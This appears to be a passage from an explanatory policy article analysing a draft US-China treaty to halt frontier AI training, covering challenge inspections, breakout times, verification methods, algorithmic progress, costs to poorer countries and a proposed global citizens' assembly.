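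The company's 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days, roughly as long as the slower route takes. The company might therefore exceed the treaty's ceiling before inspectors entered the building. That wouldn't be a disaster in itself, because the ceiling is well below the level that Scher and colleagues considered dangerous in 2025. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 19 months, so inspectors would have much longer to stop it.

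If the inspectors confirmed the breach, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. A member that had credible evidence could also take Protective Actions on its own. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack.

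This procedure works reasonably well against a medium-sized country, but much less well against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. Either could block an inspection of unregistered chips on its own territory by withholding its vote. Each would still have its own spies and its inspectors at the other's declared sites. But if the United States suspected a hidden site in China, an American president might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power on evidence that no inspector had checked.

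Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles this problem better. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. With only two members, the AI treaty could let either order an inspection in the other's territory. The draft already caps inspections at 20 per country per year, which would limit harassment. The power might still go unused, since no country had requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty by 2025.

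### Would it end the race?

The training limit alone wouldn't stop either government from fearing that the other was about to overtake it, because either could promise to obey and secretly carry on. The draft addresses this fear through inspection. Each government would have its own people in the other's data centres and a list of where the other's chips are, so it would no longer have to guess whether the other was complying. In RAND's game, a country that can see its rival holding back has much less reason to accelerate.

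An agreement between the United States and China would also affect the race between companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, describes that race as taking place inside a race between countries. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, that argument would fail, and Washington could hold all of its developers to one limit.

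How secure each government felt would depend on how quickly the other could break out of the treaty. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would leave the world's AI chips in place so people could keep using AI. Under their assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling in less than three hours and perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would have a couple of weeks to act before China had a large new model, though it might still have years before superintelligence.

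Under the draft, a country that wants to leave must first give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that planned to cheat wouldn't give notice. Destroying all the chips and the factories that make them would make a breakout take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI it already has. Scher and colleagues also mention a compromise, left out of the draft, that would let each superpower permanently shut off the other's chips. This would probably do more than any other measure to remove the fear of being overtaken. But hospitals and banks might depend on those chips by then, and a government could threaten to shut them off in an unrelated dispute.

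Even with perfect inspection, the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, while China would give up only the chance to take it. A president who thinks the United States can win safely has no reason to accept this. The treaty makes sense for American leaders only if they come to believe that winning would probably destroy the winner too, or that their lead won't last.

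Under the treaty, countries could still compete on other work to improve AI. They could race to apply existing models in factories and armies, which might bring its own dangers. But those gains would come more slowly, and be easier for a rival to copy, than gains from using AI to improve AI.

### What inspectors can't yet check

Much of the treaty depends on methods that nobody has used on this scale. The table summarises what Scher and colleagues say about each.

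| What inspectors need to know | How they would find out | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Probably works now for 10,000 chips or more |
| Whether small clusters are hidden | Sales records, police work, informants | Unclear at 1,000 chips and perhaps very hard below 100 |
| Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Inspectors on site, slower connections between chips | Possible with constant physical access; secure controls inside chips may take two to five years |
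| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, informants, auditors inside laboratories | Large projects would be hard to hide, small ones much easier |

The measure in the third row works because training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running it does. Inspectors could make operators use slow cables, which would leave the chips able to run models but almost useless for training them. If inspectors couldn't determine what a site was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off. That default is sensible because it gives owners a strong reason to cooperate.

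The draft treaty provides for much closer monitoring of training than of use, and that part now looks outdated. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 couldn't do enough research by themselves to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would also need to control the use of models, and that monitoring this might become impossible. In November 2026 METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration. A laboratory could therefore obey every limit on training while thousands of copies of a permitted model searched for better algorithms.

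To enforce a ban on such research, an inspector would need a way to recognise it. A request to make a program run faster might come from a games company or from a secret AI project, and the inspector would need to read private data to tell the difference. A treaty signed in 2027 would need rules for this that the 2025 draft doesn't contain. It might, for example, limit how many copies of the best existing models any one customer can run, but that would also restrict legitimate users.

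The two governments could start work on verification before agreeing to any halt. MIRI suggests that they begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids and similar infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, before jointly testing inspection methods. This would not require Trump to accept a global authority, and it would answer the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by developers' employees, for tools that don't yet exist. Either government could stop at any stage without having given up its position in the race.

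### When algorithms need less compute

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite estimated that the number needed falls by a factor of about three each year. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

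Suppose a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today is too dangerous to build. The treaty bans it, but better algorithms will eventually let someone train an equally capable model within the limits. The table shows how long that takes at three speeds of algorithmic progress. The first is a guess at what a fairly effective research ban might achieve, and the last is twice the historical pace, which AI researchers might reach.

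| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 10²² are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 18 | 35 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits, but this wouldn't work for long without the research ban. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After about four years it would be no more powerful than an ordinary home computer, and the treaty could work only if inspectors monitored everybody's computers. Scher and colleagues say this may be impossible, and that it would be wrong even if it were possible.

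They reluctantly support restrictions on research for this reason. Enforcement might be easier than it sounds because, by their estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government can keep track of a few hundred people, offer them other well-paid jobs and interview them now and then. It can't do the same for the tens of millions who know some machine learning, or for a secret program in which AI does the research.

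The limits on compute would delay AGI, and the length of the delay depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The treaty might hold for decades if the ban works. If it fails, each government will gradually realise that a small, well-hidden project could overtake everyone, and the race would resume in secret. Either way, the halt would be easier to maintain if it began when there were fewer chips and less capable models.

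### The price for everyone else

The draft treaty would do a lot for countries that fear entrenched inequality. If AI can't keep improving itself, the leaders can't keep extending their advantage that way. A halt lasting decades would also give poor countries far more time than they need for a five-year programme of electricity, training and data centres. Members could buy chips and run existing models, and the superpowers would fund the treaty's regular budget.

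The biggest drawback would be delay. The companies' argument about cures is much stronger against a 20-year halt than against a two-year halt, even though specialised medical AI could continue. People in poor countries, who die younger, would have the most reason to mind the delay if they expected the cures to reach them.

A halt would also preserve some inequality. American companies could go on selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, but nobody else would be allowed to build equally capable ones. A cautious state could reasonably demand something in return, such as guaranteed access to those models at a regulated price. The draft includes no such guarantee, and its plan for reaching the treaty in stages mentions shared resources but gives little detail about who would get them.

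Even modest projects would need the superpowers' permission. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters, the numbers it learns, by the pieces of text it trains on and then by six. By this estimate, a Kenyan university that trained a model for African languages with 8 billion parameters on a trillion pieces of text would need almost 5 × 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the project in person. The university would also have to let officials examine all its code and data, although they couldn't take copies. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safe uses, but either superpower could veto them.

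Ordinary members could report suspicions, request inspections and send a representative to the division that defines forbidden research. They could also attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. Amendments made by the Council would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed to them. A country such as Barbados could therefore be bound by rules that were changed after it joined, without having a vote on the changes. If it left, it would have to give up any large cluster of chips it had.

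The Council could admit other countries with power or influence over AI. The European Union, Japan or South Korea might get a seat, but Kenya probably wouldn't. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections the draft often copies, has a board of 35 countries. In one respect, though, the AI treaty would be fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States and China would have to stop too, while the nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons.

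Scher and colleagues propose concentrating power in a small Council because it can act quickly, and because neither superpower would let a majority of other countries decide its security. Both reasons are sound, but they justify giving the two governments control over urgent inspections much better than they justify letting them amend the treaty alone. Requiring amendments to have the support of, say, two-thirds of members as well as the Council would delay only changes that can wait.

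### A citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier developers and national governments. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they see the race as a stag hunt, so each side needs grounds to trust that the others will cooperate. That requires a way to check what the others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and supply the definitions of danger they apply.

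That criticism applies to the auditors under the White House Accord, but an assembly would solve only part of the problem. Whether China is training a forbidden model is a factual question, and a thousand randomly chosen people can't answer it better than inspectors can. But those people could help choose the inspectors or judge whether an inquiry was fair. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly argues that assemblies are suited to setting norms and reviewing whether decisions are legitimate, but poorly suited to technical diagnosis and emergencies. Diagnosis takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details could spread dangerous information.

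An assembly would be most useful for deciding when to end the halt. The October 2025 appeal against superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues cite, called for scientific agreement and "strong public buy-in" before anyone went ahead. Their draft has no procedure for gauging public support, so two governments could lift the ban for everyone. The Technical Body could report the remaining risk, and an assembly could decide whether the public was willing to accept it. If raising the limits required the assembly's consent as well as the Council's, the superpowers could no longer restart the race alone, though they would keep control of inspections and emergencies.

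A global assembly of 1,000 people, with seats allotted in proportion to each country's population, would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. Nearly 800 would come from countries with no seat on the Council. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. They saw it as a counterweight to national competition over AI.

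Independence would be hard to achieve. Somebody has to pay for the assembly and choose the experts who brief it, and a member from an authoritarian country may be afraid to contradict the government at home. The assembly would also have no chips, inspectors or armed forces, so its consent would matter only if the superpowers had written it into the treaty. Random selection also represents people rather than states, so Barbados would get a seat about once in 30 such assemblies, and its government would still need some other way to be heard.
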